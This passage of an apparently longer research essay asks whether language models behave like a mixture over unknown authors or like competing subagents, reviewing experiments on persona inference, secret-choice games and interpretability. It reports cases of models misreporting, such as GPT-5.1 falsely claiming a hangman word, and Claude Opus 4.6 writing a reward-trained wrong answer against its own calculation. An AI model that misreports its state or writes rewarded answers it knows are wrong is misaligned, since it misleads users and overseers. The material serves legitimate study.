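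The probability of two kind words in a row is 0.55 × 0.773 = 0.425. Drawing an author first gives 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2², which is also 0.425.

Now suppose A and B are subagents who hold a contest before every word. Each wins half the time, and the winner writes the word. The chance of a kind word is 0.55 every time, because the result of one contest doesn't affect the next.

Pooling with equal weights gives a compromise between A and B on every word. A's odds of a kind word are 9 to 1, and B's are 1 to 4. The pooled odds are the geometric mean of these, √(9 × 0.25) = 1.5, which is a probability of 0.6. This probability also stays the same throughout the text.

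In the last process, switching, one author writes at a time, and before each new word there is a 0.9 chance that the same author continues and a 0.1 chance that the other takes over. After a kind word, the probability that A wrote it is 0.818, but the possible switch lowers the probability that A writes the next word to 0.755. The chance that the next word is also kind is then 0.728.

| Process | First word kind | Next word kind, after a kind word | Next word kind, after an unkind word | Ten-word texts with four to seven kind words |
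|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture over one unknown author | 0.55 | 0.773 | 0.278 | 10% |
| Switching, 0.9 chance of staying | 0.55 | 0.728 | 0.332 | 41% |
| Fresh contest for each word | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 80% |
| Equal-weight pooling | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 78% |

The processes are hard to tell apart by their first word or by their average number of kind words, which is five and a half out of ten for all but pooling. They differ in how the kind words bunch together. Of the mixture's ten-word texts, 46% have at least eight kind words and 44% have at most three, so nearly all of them read like A's work or like B's. Under pooling, the most common number of kind words is six. Such a text blends the two authors, and A would write one about 1% of the time and B even less often.

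The mixture also becomes hard to shift once it strongly favors one author. After nine kind words and one unkind word, the odds on A are about 95,000 to one, and another unkind word divides them only by eight. With just these two authors, a model that had been polite for a whole page would almost never turn nasty and stay nasty. It could do so quite easily if the mixture included a third author who is polite for a page and then becomes nasty to the reader. Predictions from the mixture therefore depend heavily on which authors it includes.

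The example rules out only some kinds of competition. A and B could fight once, before the first word, with the winner writing the entire text. If each wins half of these fights, the finished texts match the mixture exactly, so their statistics can't distinguish this kind of competition from a single unknown author. Changing what A stands to gain might distinguish them, as it does with Humphrys's agents.

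### Whether the mixture is an empty description

Anyone can describe any process as a mixture of authors if they have enough freedom to invent the authors. In the fresh contest, a ten-word text can have any of 1,024 patterns of kind and unkind words. We can invent one author for each pattern, who can write only that pattern, and set that author's prior to the probability that the contest produces it. The mixture over these authors reproduces the contest exactly, so a critic could fairly say that the formula explains nothing because it fits any process.

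The reply is that an author must be a source with stable habits that would also show up in other texts. A nurse who writes letters also writes shopping lists and complaints to the council, and a predictor can use what it learns about her from one to predict the others. The 1,024 invented authors have no habits beyond their single patterns. If A and B are the only candidates, the mixture can't imitate the contest. Someone who claims that a model is unsure which author is writing should therefore say in advance what the possible authors are like, because otherwise no result could count against the claim.

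The other difficulty is that a network could compute the mixture by running every author in parallel. The nurse and the con man would then be active at once, which looks like the rivalry that Plato and Humphrys describe.

Weather forecasters do something similar when they run fifty simulations of tomorrow's weather and announce a 40% chance of rain because it rains in twenty of them. All fifty run together and the forecast combines them, but they don't compete with each other. How many show rain depends on the physics and the measurements. Likewise, the con man's weight in a mixture depends on how well he accounts for the words so far. If he can write just like a nurse, his letter barely shifts the weights.

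Parallel computation would become competition if something raised the con man's weight because his continuation served an aim. One branch of research models a network as a group of agents that pool their preferences, and examining a network's internals might reveal such a process. The mixture formula doesn't include this process, but it doesn't rule it out.

A network may not need to simulate each possible author separately. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the text of 82 million Amazon reviews without showing it the star ratings. One unit came to track whether the reviewer was pleased, and its value alone was enough to classify reviews as positive or negative with 92% accuracy. When the researchers fixed the unit at one extreme or the other, the network wrote favourable or unfavourable reviews to match. The network seems to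 have largely used this one number in place of separate simulations of a pleased reviewer and a disappointed one. Ortega and colleagues add that engineers train a network to produce the left-hand side of the formula directly, without ever writing out the sum over hidden causes, and that these causes may be ones nobody has thought of.

### Texts with several speakers

Novels, interviews and internet forum arguments all contain several voices, so a model predicting them must change voice repeatedly. At first sight, this fits switching better than it fits a single author.

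In the model that Xie and colleagues use, each document has a single concept, which determines how hidden states change from word to word. A play fits this structure well. The playwright stays the same while the speaker changes, and knowing the playwright helps to predict who speaks next and how. The term P(next word | author, text) already covers this, because an author's next word can depend on which character is speaking.

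This reply is weaker when the speakers are separate people. A forum argument between two strangers, unlike a play, has no single author. We can still treat the whole thread as one source, with typical participants and typical ways of quarrelling, but this "author" is then only a name for the thread's regularities. The strangers have opposed aims, and the text records a real conflict between them. That doesn't imply a conflict inside the model that predicts the thread, just as a stenographer who records a divorce hearing need not be in conflict with herself.

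In a play the speaker changes at the start of a new line, and on a forum at the start of a new post. A model that learned from such texts should therefore change voice at those places and rarely in the middle of a sentence, whereas in the worked example's switching process a change is equally likely before any word.

### What the uncertainty is about

When a model writes the letter itself, there is no hidden fact about the author, so it is unclear what the model could be uncertain about.

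One answer is that the weights on possible authors are counterfactual estimates of who would have written this opening if it had come from the same source as the training texts. An insurer can likewise estimate the accident risk of a nineteen-year-old with a sports car before any such customer applies, and the estimate can be right or wrong even though it is about nobody in particular. Andreas gives a similar account, in which the opening constrains a hypothetical author and affects the rest of the text in the same way as if the model had begun with a real author's beliefs.

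The counterfactual answer works best for openings that resemble many training texts. For an opening unlike any of them, there is no frequency to estimate, and the weights depend on how the network generalises. The answer also suits base models better than post-trained ones. AI assistants wrote hardly any of the training texts, so once post-training has changed the model's habits, it makes little sense to ask how often an author from those texts would have written a given reply.

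*Fictionalism about Personas* defends fictionalism, the view that a persona is a fictional character that the model generates, which leaves no hidden author to identify. It argues that realism, the view that the model itself has the persona's mental states, can't explain how training would produce those states. It also argues that simulationism, the view that the model simulates the persona, raises hard conceptual problems when taken literally. If a novelist hasn't decided whether the butler did it, there is no fact about the butler's guilt for the novelist to be unsure of. Similarly, under fictionalism the posterior describes how the story might continue, and a conflict between two characters is a fact about the story.

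The philosophers Keeling and Street (2026) think that characters in chatbot conversations may be more than fiction. Their paper, *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, responds to Jonathan Birch, who argues that the lasting companion a chatbot user seems to talk to is an illusion. Birch points out that ten replies in one conversation might come from ten copies of a model in ten data centres, with only the transcript to connect them. Keeling and Street reply that the character exists in the exchange between the user and the model and doesn't have to be located in any one copy.

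Keeling and Street rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a "real pattern", which lets us describe or predict something more efficiently than a list of all its details would. In the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off by simple rules, a shape called a glider moves across the grid. Most people can predict the grid better by following the glider than by tracking every cell. Keeling and Street consider it plausible that a character really has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it makes a conversation predictable in the same way.

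The mixture formula supports one part of their case. The weights depend only on the text so far, so copies of the model in different data centres need to share only the transcript to compute the same weights. By their own standard, though, a character needs a stable pattern of behaviour, and the start of a text provides little of one because many quite different characters still have substantial weight. Any mind would have to emerge as the text narrowed the possibilities, which is very different from many minds competing from the first word.

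Keeling and Street also accept that talking about a character's mind can be useful even when the character doesn't have one. They describe two friends, Roberta and Callum, who play a Ruthless Queen and a bard, Cadenza, in a game of Dungeons & Dragons. One can predict the game quite well by treating the Queen and the bard as having minds. But the players' two minds explain the game better than four minds would, so the characters have no minds of their own. They deny that a chatbot's character is like this, because they reject the idea that a model with a mind plays the character as Roberta plays the Queen.

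Whether they are right depends on how well goals explain what chatbots do. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) ask whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough that goals best explain them. They find its behaviour in games suggestive of goals, but the evidence as a whole inconclusive.

The counterfactual reading is enough to interpret the weights in the mixture, at least in base models. Fictionalists and realists disagree about what a character is once the text has made one probable, but both could accept the same weights. Their disagreement matters more to whether anyone is there to want things, and neither side's answer requires a text to have more than one author.

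### When a model's own words mislead it

The mixture formula treats every word of the text as evidence, including words the model has just written. Ortega and colleagues show how this can go wrong.

They imagine two boxes, one with a prize and one with a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices, which don't show how the expert knew. If it watches the expert open the left box, it can correctly predict a prize. When the model has to choose for itself, it doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say the left one. In its records, the expert found a prize every time they opened the left box, so the model predicts a prize with certainty, although the real chance is one half.

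The mistake comes from including the probability that the expert would take the chosen action in each hidden situation. After an action and its result, the ordinary Bayesian update multiplies each situation's prior by this probability and by the probability of the result. If the model chose the action without knowing the situation, the action is not evidence about the situation, so the update should use only the result as evidence.

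Ortega and colleagues show the consequences in a simulation with five slot machines. The best one pays out with a probability of 0.75 and the others with 0.25. The expert mostly plays the best machine but sometimes plays another. In one run, an imitator that treated its own choices as evidence played the same wrong machine from the third round to the twentieth and won only five times in all. In two other runs, one such imitator found the best machine and the other mostly played a wrong one. Imitators that learned only from the payouts explored for longer and were mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three runs.

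They also invent a conversation with a fast-food chatbot. The chatbot says the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts a customer's correction that it has tacos, and then goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again. On Ortega and colleagues' account, this happens because the chatbot treats its own earlier guess as evidence about the menu. An observer might suspect that a stubborn part of the system keeps pushing cheeseburgers, but the account doesn't require any part of the system to prefer them.

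A model can't solve the problem by ignoring its own words completely. If the model in the worked example did so, A and B would both keep a weight of 0.5, and every word would be kind with a probability of 0.55. It would write exactly the texts that a fresh contest for each word produces. To keep to one author, a model has to use its own words as evidence about which author it is writing as, but it should not use them as evidence about the menu. A model that has begun a letter as a nurse should continue as a nurse, but its own sentence about the money isn't evidence that there was any money.

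Ortega and colleagues expect the error to be negligible when outside information settles the hidden facts, and large when that information is ambiguous and the model can't get more. A chatbot that has been given the menu, for example, should have no trouble because the menu settles the facts it needs.

Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, extend the problem to uncertainty about who is acting. In their card game, a player chooses a heart or a diamond in each of three rounds. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. A model learns from players who choose at random. Only a quarter of those who start with a diamond win, compared with half of those who start with a heart, so two-thirds of the winners started with a heart. Asked to play like a winner, the model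 therefore starts with a heart two-thirds of the time, even though after a diamond it would play two more diamonds and win. It usually avoids the better opening because it predicts its own later moves as if a random player would make them.

Further training on a model's own attempts can reduce both errors. Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on records of experts opening a padlock with fifteen switches, the last five of which had a new setting in every game. The experts knew the code, so the network learned to treat a switch as correct once someone had flipped it, and it wrongly did the same with its own guesses. After more training on its own attempts, with the failures marked, a measure of this error fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate hardly changed, at about 17%, so the extra training had mainly stopped it from treating its guesses as correct. Post-training often includes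 learning from a model's own outputs, which may be one reason it helps, although Douglas and colleagues did not test full-scale language models.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) later found a related effect in larger models. The researchers gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, and had them keep a running total as new words came up. They then edited the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more of these answers were wrong, the less accurate the models were at the hundredth turn. The effect was no smaller in larger models, but models that reason at length before answering were largely unaffected.

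Uncertainty about the author would explain the drop in accuracy, since a page full of wrong sums suggests a writer who is bad at sums. Sinha and colleagues propose more generally that training on next-word prediction makes a model continue whatever pattern it finds. That tendency would produce the same decline even if the model made no estimate of who was writing. Neither explanation requires a subagent that gains from mistakes.

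A model that reasons before answering can still be swayed by its own text. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers stopped a model partway through its reasoning about a move on a grid and added a sentence in the same voice, saying that its second-choice move was correct. In the cases they analysed, if the model had given its first choice a probability below 0.7, its preferred move always changed to the one in the sentence. Even when that probability was at least 0.95, the preferred move changed 62.5% of the time. A person who has just written that a move is correct will nearly always play it, so a model that predicts such a person well would change its move too.

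## Whether model outputs behave like uncertainty about one author

If a language model is uncertain about which single author is writing, its uncertainty should shrink as the text grows, and each finished text should read like one author's work. If subagents competed again for every word, the text would never settle on one author. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues described a game of twenty questions that provides an early check on which of these a chatbot resembles.

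### The secret object

When a chatbot hosts a game of twenty questions, it may reveal a different object if the user regenerates its final answer, because it never settled on one. This behaviour is consistent with a posterior over players with different objects in mind, which narrows with each answer.

A group of agents could also produce a changed answer, so the change can't show that only one agent is at work. *Demystifying the oracle* (2026), which describes a classroom version of the game, likens the chatbot's behaviour to a "surprise version" of twenty questions described by the physicist John Archibald Wheeler, in which nobody fixes an object beforehand. Suppose several guests take turns answering, and each privately thinks of a different object that fits all the answers so far. The guesser would hear consistent answers, but the object revealed at the end would depend on who spoke last.

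The game does rule out a choice hidden inside the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) explains that the same text always produces the same internal state in an ordinary language model. If two runs share every word up to the final question and then give different answers, the difference must have arisen while the model was sampling the words of the final answer.

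This argument also disposes of a rival that the statistics of finished texts could not exclude. Two subagents might fight once, before the first word, with the winner writing everything. But before the first word every run is in the same state, so an ordinary language model has nowhere to keep the result of such a fight. A subagent could win one run and lose another only by getting its words into the text, and any lasting advantage would have to come from those words. (A model that reasons before it answers can record a choice in its reasoning, but that reasoning is also text.)

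Shkolnikov gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, ten numbered options and told them to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". When Shkolnikov later asked which option they had chosen, their answers were spread over all ten. When the prompt stated the secret choice, the models gave that option about 99.9% of the probability. In another condition, the sampling step picked an option, Shkolnikov added it to the conversation, and the models kept to it in about 99% of continuations.

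The mixture formula predicts this pattern. Players with any of the ten secrets fit the text until a choice appears in it, and afterwards only one kind of player fits. But the evidence isn't strong, because a model that looked up the number in the conversation would produce the same pattern.

The experiment does undermine one kind of evidence that beliefs change inside a model. Other researchers had interrupted a guessing game at several points to ask what the model had chosen, and took its changing answers as a sign that its belief was drifting. Shkolnikov found the same drift in answers when the text contained no secret choice, but it almost vanished when the text contained one.

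Asking the model directly doesn't help much. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (2026) records a game in which GPT-5.1 replies to the player that its five-letter word has no A. When pressed to be honest, it replies that it never stored a word. The second reply is probably true, but the model generated it in response to the question, just as it would have generated a word if the player had given up and asked for one.

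Models can represent something other than what they are writing about. According to *internal state control is a general property of llms*, a model writing an unrelated sentence represents a concept more strongly when told to think about it than when told not to. The effect appeared in 14 models ranging from 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. But the prompts in those experiments named the concept, while a request to pick a secret number doesn't specify which number to represent.

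### Ten answers that should add up to one

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*, tested 17 post-trained models with the guessing game. They gave each model a conversation in which the assistant had already said that it had thought of a whole number from 1 to 10. They asked 200 times whether the number was 1, restarting from that point each time, and did the same for 2 through 10. If people played this game honestly, the proportions who said yes to each of the ten numbers would add up to one.

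Seven of the models never answered yes. Only three had totals within 0.2 of one: the August 2024 version of GPT-4o (1.085) and two sizes of Llama 3.1 (0.98 and 1.195). Huang and colleagues conclude that the models fail because they don't really think of a number.

But a model could pass without thinking of a number. Suppose an ideal predictor gives 7 a probability of 0.3 and divides the other 0.7 among the remaining numbers. It will say yes to 7 in 30% of runs, and its yes rates for the ten numbers will add up to one because the probabilities do. The game is therefore a better test of the mixture than of memory, and most of the models failed it. Even the version of GPT-4o that passed seems to have done so by chance. When the number had to be between 1 and 3, its rates added up to 2.18, and when it could be as high as 30, they added up to zero.

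A total of zero is arguably consistent with the mixture, because these models were writing as the Assistant. A chatbot with no number in mind would be right to say no ten times, so a mixture with most of its weight on honest chatbots would score zero. This doesn't explain a total of 2.18, which no honest player could produce, whether or not they had picked a number. Base models would be a fairer test, since their training text contains many people who play such games and few chatbots.

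Huang and colleagues also had two 2024 models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, imagine an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with familiar things, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 27 of 200 games, and GPT-4o mini in none. Contradictions were most common after 30 to 40 questions for GPT-4o and after 20 to 30 for GPT-4o mini. The models' answers stayed consistent only for a while, whereas an ideal mixture over honest, competent players would never contradict itself, because an object that an answer rules out has zero weight from then on.

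### Posteriors inside small networks

Nobody can calculate the correct posterior for a full-scale model, because nobody knows the true prior over everyone who wrote its training text. Researchers instead train small networks on artificial text from a hidden source they designed. They can then use Bayes' rule to calculate exactly what an ideal predictor would believe after each symbol, and look for that belief inside the network.

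*Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) did this with transformers, the type of network that most language models use. In its main example, the hidden source moves between three states, and its current state affects which symbol it emits. After each symbol, Bayes' rule gives a probability for each state. The three probabilities add up to one, so they define a point in a triangle. The points for all possible sequences of symbols form a fractal.

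The researchers trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol. They then recorded its internal activity at every position and searched for a flat slice of that activity that reproduced the triangle. The slice they found closely matched the predicted fractal, and closer matches were associated with better predictions.

Training a network only to predict can therefore lead it to represent something close to the correct posterior. Two numbers are enough to describe a point in a triangle, so a network can represent its uncertainty between three possibilities without running three rival predictors. The network in the experiment may still have had such predictors, but storing the posterior didn't require them.

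The hidden states in this example change as the sequence goes on, so the network's uncertainty is about the source's current state. This is more like not knowing which scene of a play a line comes from than not knowing who wrote the play.

In *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) studied something closer to authors. They trained a small transformer on arithmetic equations written by four invented agents. Each operator had a true meaning, such as addition, and a false one, such as subtraction. In one version of the training text, two agents usually used the true meaning of every operator and the other two usually used the false one. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators, so no agent was reliable in general.

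They then tried to use the network's internal state just before it answered to predict whether the answer would be true. They fitted this readout on half of the operators and tested it on the rest. It worked better when the training text contained generally truthful agents. The network seems to have learned "truthful author" as a type when the training text contained such authors. This agrees with the mixture view, in which the network's behavior depends on the authors behind the training text.

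In Alpaca, an early post-trained model, the same kind of readout predicted whether an answer would be truthful before the model began writing it. Its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was about 65%. The readout did no better than chance on the fixed instructions at the start of the prompt and improved as the model read the question, as an estimate of who is speaking should. But Joshi and colleagues warn that the readout may be picking up the style of the question or a false assumption in it, and a score of 65% is easily compatible with that explanation.

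### The martingale test

Full-scale models might depart from Bayes' rule even if small networks trained on simple sources follow it. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) tested full-scale models on data whose order carries no information.

Their example is a drug company that has results for 50 of the 100 patients in a trial and uses a language model to fill in the rest. The model should give patient 60 the same probability of recovering as patient 51, averaged over all the ways it might fill in patients 51 to 59. This is the martingale property. If the average drifts, the model's prediction has changed because of patients it made up.

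Falck and colleagues gave language models 50 tosses of a biased coin and had them continue the sequence. The models, all from 2023 or earlier, included GPT-3, GPT-4, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B. They checked whether the average result stayed constant along the continuation, and whether tosses far apart were as strongly related as tosses close together. They also compared each model with an ideal Bayesian predictor that had seen the same tosses.

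Over the next 25 tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of the ideal predictor, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 tosses, the models left that range more often. When the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model but GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test, and GPT-3.5 failed under other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed when the data were short descriptions of patients' symptoms and diseases.

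Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that models learn from their prompts in a Bayesian way. That conclusion is too strong when applied to the mixture over authors, because their test assumes that the model treats the tosses as coming from one unchanging coin. A Bayesian predictor trained on web pages might reasonably expect a list of tosses to end or to give way to a different list, and it would then fail the test even though it updated perfectly.

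Falck and colleagues discuss a related difficulty. If a model has a small chance of departing from the task at each step, the chance that it departs at some point grows with the length of the continuation. A 1% chance per toss becomes 22% over 25 tosses and 63% over 100. They therefore concentrate on short continuations. The same effect would also explain why the models do worse over long ones.

Failing the martingale test isn't evidence for competing subagents either. In the worked example, authors A and B write kind words with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2. Under the mixture, if the first word is kind, every later word has a 0.773 probability of being kind, averaged over the words in between. If the authors can switch, the probability is 0.728 for the second word and 0.693 for the third, and keeps falling towards 0.55. If subagents compete afresh for each word, the probability stays at 0.55,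 so this kind of competition passes the test. Pooling also passes. The models' failures over long continuations look more like switching than like either kind of competition, though ordinary approximation errors could also produce them.

Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models' uncertainty fell as they saw more tosses. It fell more slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 than in an ideal predictor, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident after only a few tosses. The largest GPT-3 model and Mistral came closer to the ideal. GPT-3 also did better on the coin tosses than GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Falck and colleagues suggest that post-training may be the reason. If they are right, the mixture formula fits base models better than assistants.

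In later work, Baker and colleagues make a more limited claim for the formula. They say it has proved a good approximation in synthetic settings, such as learning a linear relationship from examples in a prompt. For a real trained network, they expect it to hold only after a long enough stretch of text, and only if the network's errors are well behaved. Neither condition conflicts with what Falck and colleagues found.

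### Who a model thinks wrote a text

The weights in a mixture depend on how likely each author was to have written the text so far. A researcher can also ask a model directly to judge who wrote a text. G. (2026), in *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona*, had Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct write one-sentence summaries of 30 news articles as each of 22 personas, including a librarian, a pirate, a dragon and Shakespeare. G. then had the model read the summaries as each persona, and as the plain Assistant, and answer whether it had written them. The result is a table with 23 judges and 22 writers.

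The personas were fairly good at recognising their own summaries, claiming them with an average probability of 0.78. No other judge claimed a persona's summaries with a higher probability than that persona did. The Assistant claimed the librarian's summaries with a probability of 0.89 and the pirate's with 0.05. Judgements among the more colourful personas were lopsided. As a pirate, the model claimed the dragon's summaries with a probability of 0.97, but as a dragon it claimed the pirate's with only 0.30.

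G. looked for a rule behind these judgements by measuring how unsure the model is about each next word when it reads a summary as a given persona. The Assistant tended to disown a summary if it was much less sure of the words than the persona who wrote them. Across the 22 personas, this gap in uncertainty had a correlation of −0.81 with the Assistant's claims of authorship.

The same rule failed for judges such as the pirate and the dragon. Their claims depended on how sure they were of the words compared with how sure the Assistant was, even when the Assistant was unrelated to the text. G. tried 23 personas as the standard of comparison, and the Assistant was among the best three for seven of the eight most distinctive judges.

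G. proposes that the model makes a Bayesian comparison between two hypotheses, "I wrote this" and "someone else did", with the Assistant standing in for the someone else. G. calls the idea speculative and didn't test it directly. It is also partly a post hoc fix for the failure of the more obvious Bayesian comparison, between the judge and the actual writer. G. supposes that comparison failed because the model can draw only on the persona in its prompt and the Assistant, since the prompt doesn't identify the other possible writers.

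Judging authorship is a different task from writing. A critic can recognise a page of Dickens without being unsure who is writing her own review. G.'s prompts also specified the model's persona, which removed most of the uncertainty that the mixture is supposed to describe. The table shows that the model is sensitive to how well a text fits a persona, which a mixture needs, but not that the model uses this sensitivity to choose its next word.

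A smaller experiment in the same paper measures the model's predictions directly. G. had the model answer a question about the night sky as a noir detective, a pirate captain and a drill sergeant. The model then read each answer under a prompt saying it was a helpful assistant, and G. recorded a penalty for each token, which was higher the worse the model predicted it. Over the first 20 tokens, the average penalty was two to three times as high as when the model read the same answer under the role's own prompt. By 80 tokens, the gap had narrowed considerably.

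This is how a predictor should behave if it initially favours the Assistant as the author and gradually shifts towards the pirate. A mixture assigns a whole text a probability of at least P(author) × P(text | author), so its total extra penalty for not knowing the author is at most −ln P(author). If the pirate's prior is one in a thousand, the total is at most 6.9, however long the text is. G. reports running averages, which fall whenever the opening words are the most surprising, so a stricter test would add up the extra penalty and check whether the total stops growing.

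### Many replies to one prompt

The most direct way to test whether a model's replies each reflect a single author is to sample many replies to a prompt that leaves the author open, then check whether each reply keeps to one author's traits or mixes the traits of several. Suppose either a cheerful nurse or a menacing con man could have written the prompt's opening words. Uncertainty about a single author should make some replies cheerful throughout and others menacing throughout, while a blend of the two should make most replies a little of each.

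A researcher can measure this by scoring the two halves of each reply separately. In the worked example, the number of kind words in the first five words of a text correlates at 0.83 with the number in the last five under the mixture. The correlation is 0.39 with switching, and zero with pooling or a fresh contest for each word. All the replies must come from the same prompt, because different prompts would make the halves of a reply resemble each other under any of these processes.

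Small networks have in effect passed this test. In Andreas's imaginary encyclopedia, an article that mixed claims from the two opposed camps would have looked like the work of a contributor who believes everything. Such articles made up 36% of the network's output, against a third of its training text, so the network can't have mixed the camps' claims often.

In a more precise case, Baker and colleagues trained a small transformer on sequences of symbols whose hidden sources favoured the symbols to different degrees. They then had it generate 5,000 sequences of 2,000 symbols each, without a prompt, and estimated the source behind each sequence from how often each symbol appeared. They treat the method as valid because they checked the resulting spread of sources against the prior used in training. If the network had instead used the same fixed probabilities throughout, there would have been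 no spread of sources to recover. A symbol with a fixed probability of 0.55, for example, would have made up between 53% and 57% of the symbols in about 95% of the sequences.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, use nearly the same design with larger models. They took conversations from five collections, including Reddit threads and chats with AI systems, and had base models and their post-trained versions write a human speaker's next turn eight times per context. Real human turns were about as predictable to the base models as their own samples, as expected if both come from the same mixture. To the post-trained versions, their own samples were very predictable and the human turns much less so.

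Kang and colleagues also argue that if a prompt gives only a few facts about a speaker, two replies will often disagree about everything else. They don't consider this an error, because each reply describes a different person who fits those facts. If a researcher wants later replies to agree with one of these replies, they have to add its new details to the prompt. Similarly, the output of Shkolnikov's models stayed consistent with a secret number only once the number was in the text.

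Differences between replies are only half of the clustering test, however, since replies would also differ if a new contest decided each word. The other half is whether the traits within a reply belong together, which can't be determined from how predictable a turn is. Eight replies to each of about a thousand Reddit contexts would be enough to test this, if someone scored both halves of every reply and compared replies to the same context. Kang and colleagues warn that base models can lose track of a speaker's intentions over a long conversation, which is closer to switching than to a settled author.

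A model could produce replies that are cheerful or menacing throughout merely by copying the tone of its last sentence, without estimating anything about the writer. Better traits to test are ones that go together in people but have no words in common, such as British spelling and temperatures in Celsius. If replies that happen to begin with British spelling later use Celsius more often than other replies to the same prompt, the model may be guessing about the writer, since copying can't explain the link.

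Post-trained models are harder to test this way because they write nearly everything in one voice, so there are few differences between replies to explain. Testing is easier when a model is friendly in some replies and hostile in others, which can happen after further training on a narrow task.

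## Whether rival processes compete inside a model as it writes

A model's replies can't reveal a rival process that was active at every step and lost every time. To find one, researchers have to examine the network's activity as it chooses a word.

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer reads a long list of numbers and adds to it, and the last step turns the result into a score for every possible next token. Many components affect each score, and often some raise it while others lower it. Such simultaneous activity is hard to prove in people but ordinary in a language model. It is much harder to show that the opposed components have aims, or that they are personas rather than mechanisms.

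### A default refusal

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic describe two opposed groups of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A feature is a pattern of internal activity that researchers can link to a meaning, such as a particular city or an apology. One group is active by default and pushes the model towards replying that it can't answer. When the model recognises a name, the second group becomes active and inhibits the first.

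If a user asks about a famous footballer, for example, recognition of the name suppresses the refusal and the model answers. If the user makes up a name, the refusal stays on. The researchers suggest that many hallucinations (confident false statements) happen when this suppression goes wrong. A familiar name might suppress the refusal even when the model lacks the fact the user asked for.

Both groups work during the same pass through the network, and one directly reduces the activity of the other, so they do oppose each other at the same time. It is less clear whether the refusal features have an aim. Even the simple Hide agent in Humphrys's creature has one, because it heads for shelter from wherever the creature is. To have an aim in that sense, the refusal features would have to prevent an answer by some other means, such as changing the subject, when the usual one was blocked, and nothing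 in the circuit requires them to.

Together, the two groups of features carry out one sensible policy for the Assistant, so they aren't rival personas either. A librarian follows much the same policy when she answers questions about people she has heard of and otherwise admits that she doesn't know.

### Denying that 3 + 5 = 8

Marks and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5 contradicted itself when a user asked whether 3 + 5 = 8. The model was set to write out its reasoning before replying, and in that reasoning it confirmed the sum. It then began its reply with "No" and called the sum incorrect, but immediately reversed itself, apologised, and affirmed that 3 + 5 = 8.

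The "No" seems to come from a strong bias towards that answer in yes-or-no questions about simple arithmetic. Marks and colleagues guess that the network is trying to depict the Assistant but holds two inconsistent beliefs about it. One is that the Assistant answers "No" to questions like this, perhaps because they look like trick questions, and the other is that the Assistant is helpful and knowledgeable. They compare the network to an actor who tries to make a character believable but may fail because the stage directions contradict each other.

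On this explanation, the two influences are inconsistent beliefs about one character, so there is no second persona. The case is still evidence that the model doesn't behave like an ideal mixture over human authors. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that people on the internet don't often flip-flop about simple facts. Once the reasoning had confirmed the sum, an ideal mixture would have put nearly all its weight on authors who would answer yes.

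A competing subagent doesn't explain the reply any better. A part of the model that aimed to deny the sum would have had reason to keep denying it, for instance by inventing an argument, but the denial lasted only one sentence. We would expect this from a bias that acts mainly on the first word after a yes-or-no question. If so, asking "What is 3 + 5?" should prevent the denial, whereas a subagent opposed to the answer 8 would still have reason to resist it.

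### Answer thrashing

A longer struggle appears in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published in February 2026 to describe its tests of the model. During training, the model's written reasoning sometimes switched back and forth between two answers, which Anthropic calls "answer thrashing". In the published example, the model repeatedly calculates that the area of a triangle is 24 but then writes 48. It writes that it keeps giving 48 by accident and suggests that a demon has possessed it. It then calculates 24 again and gives 48 as its final answer.

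The correct answer was 24, but the training data wrongly listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels, but saw no such distressed behaviour in ordinary trial use. Its researchers traced the 48 to a feature for saying "48" that was already active while the model read the problem. They also used an "activation oracle", which describes a model's internal activity in words. For one token of the problem, it described a classic geometry problem whose standard answer is 48.

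The memorised answer was therefore present before the reasoning began, and the network could draw on it at every later step. The model keeps writing 48 while also writing that 48 is wrong, which is the closest parallel in a language model to Leontius, who cursed his eyes while he stared at the corpses.

Such competition can arise from the way a network combines scores, because adding to a word's score multiplies its odds. In a made-up example, the calculation alone would favour 24 over 48 by 20 to 1, and the memorised answer alone would favour 48 over 24 by 50 to 1. Together they would favour 48 by 2.5 to 1, so the model would write 48 about 71% of the time and 24 the rest. When two strong influences nearly cancel, the model can be almost equally likely to write either answer each time it mentions one.

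Still, nothing in the transcript suggests that the push towards 48 serves an aim. A process aimed at getting a grader to accept 48 would have done better to invent an error in the calculation, but the final answer of 48 comes directly after a correct derivation of 24. Changing the lengths in the problem would test this. If 48 was memorised, the push towards it would either persist or disappear, while a process that sought the grader's approval would try to work out which answer the grader would now accept.

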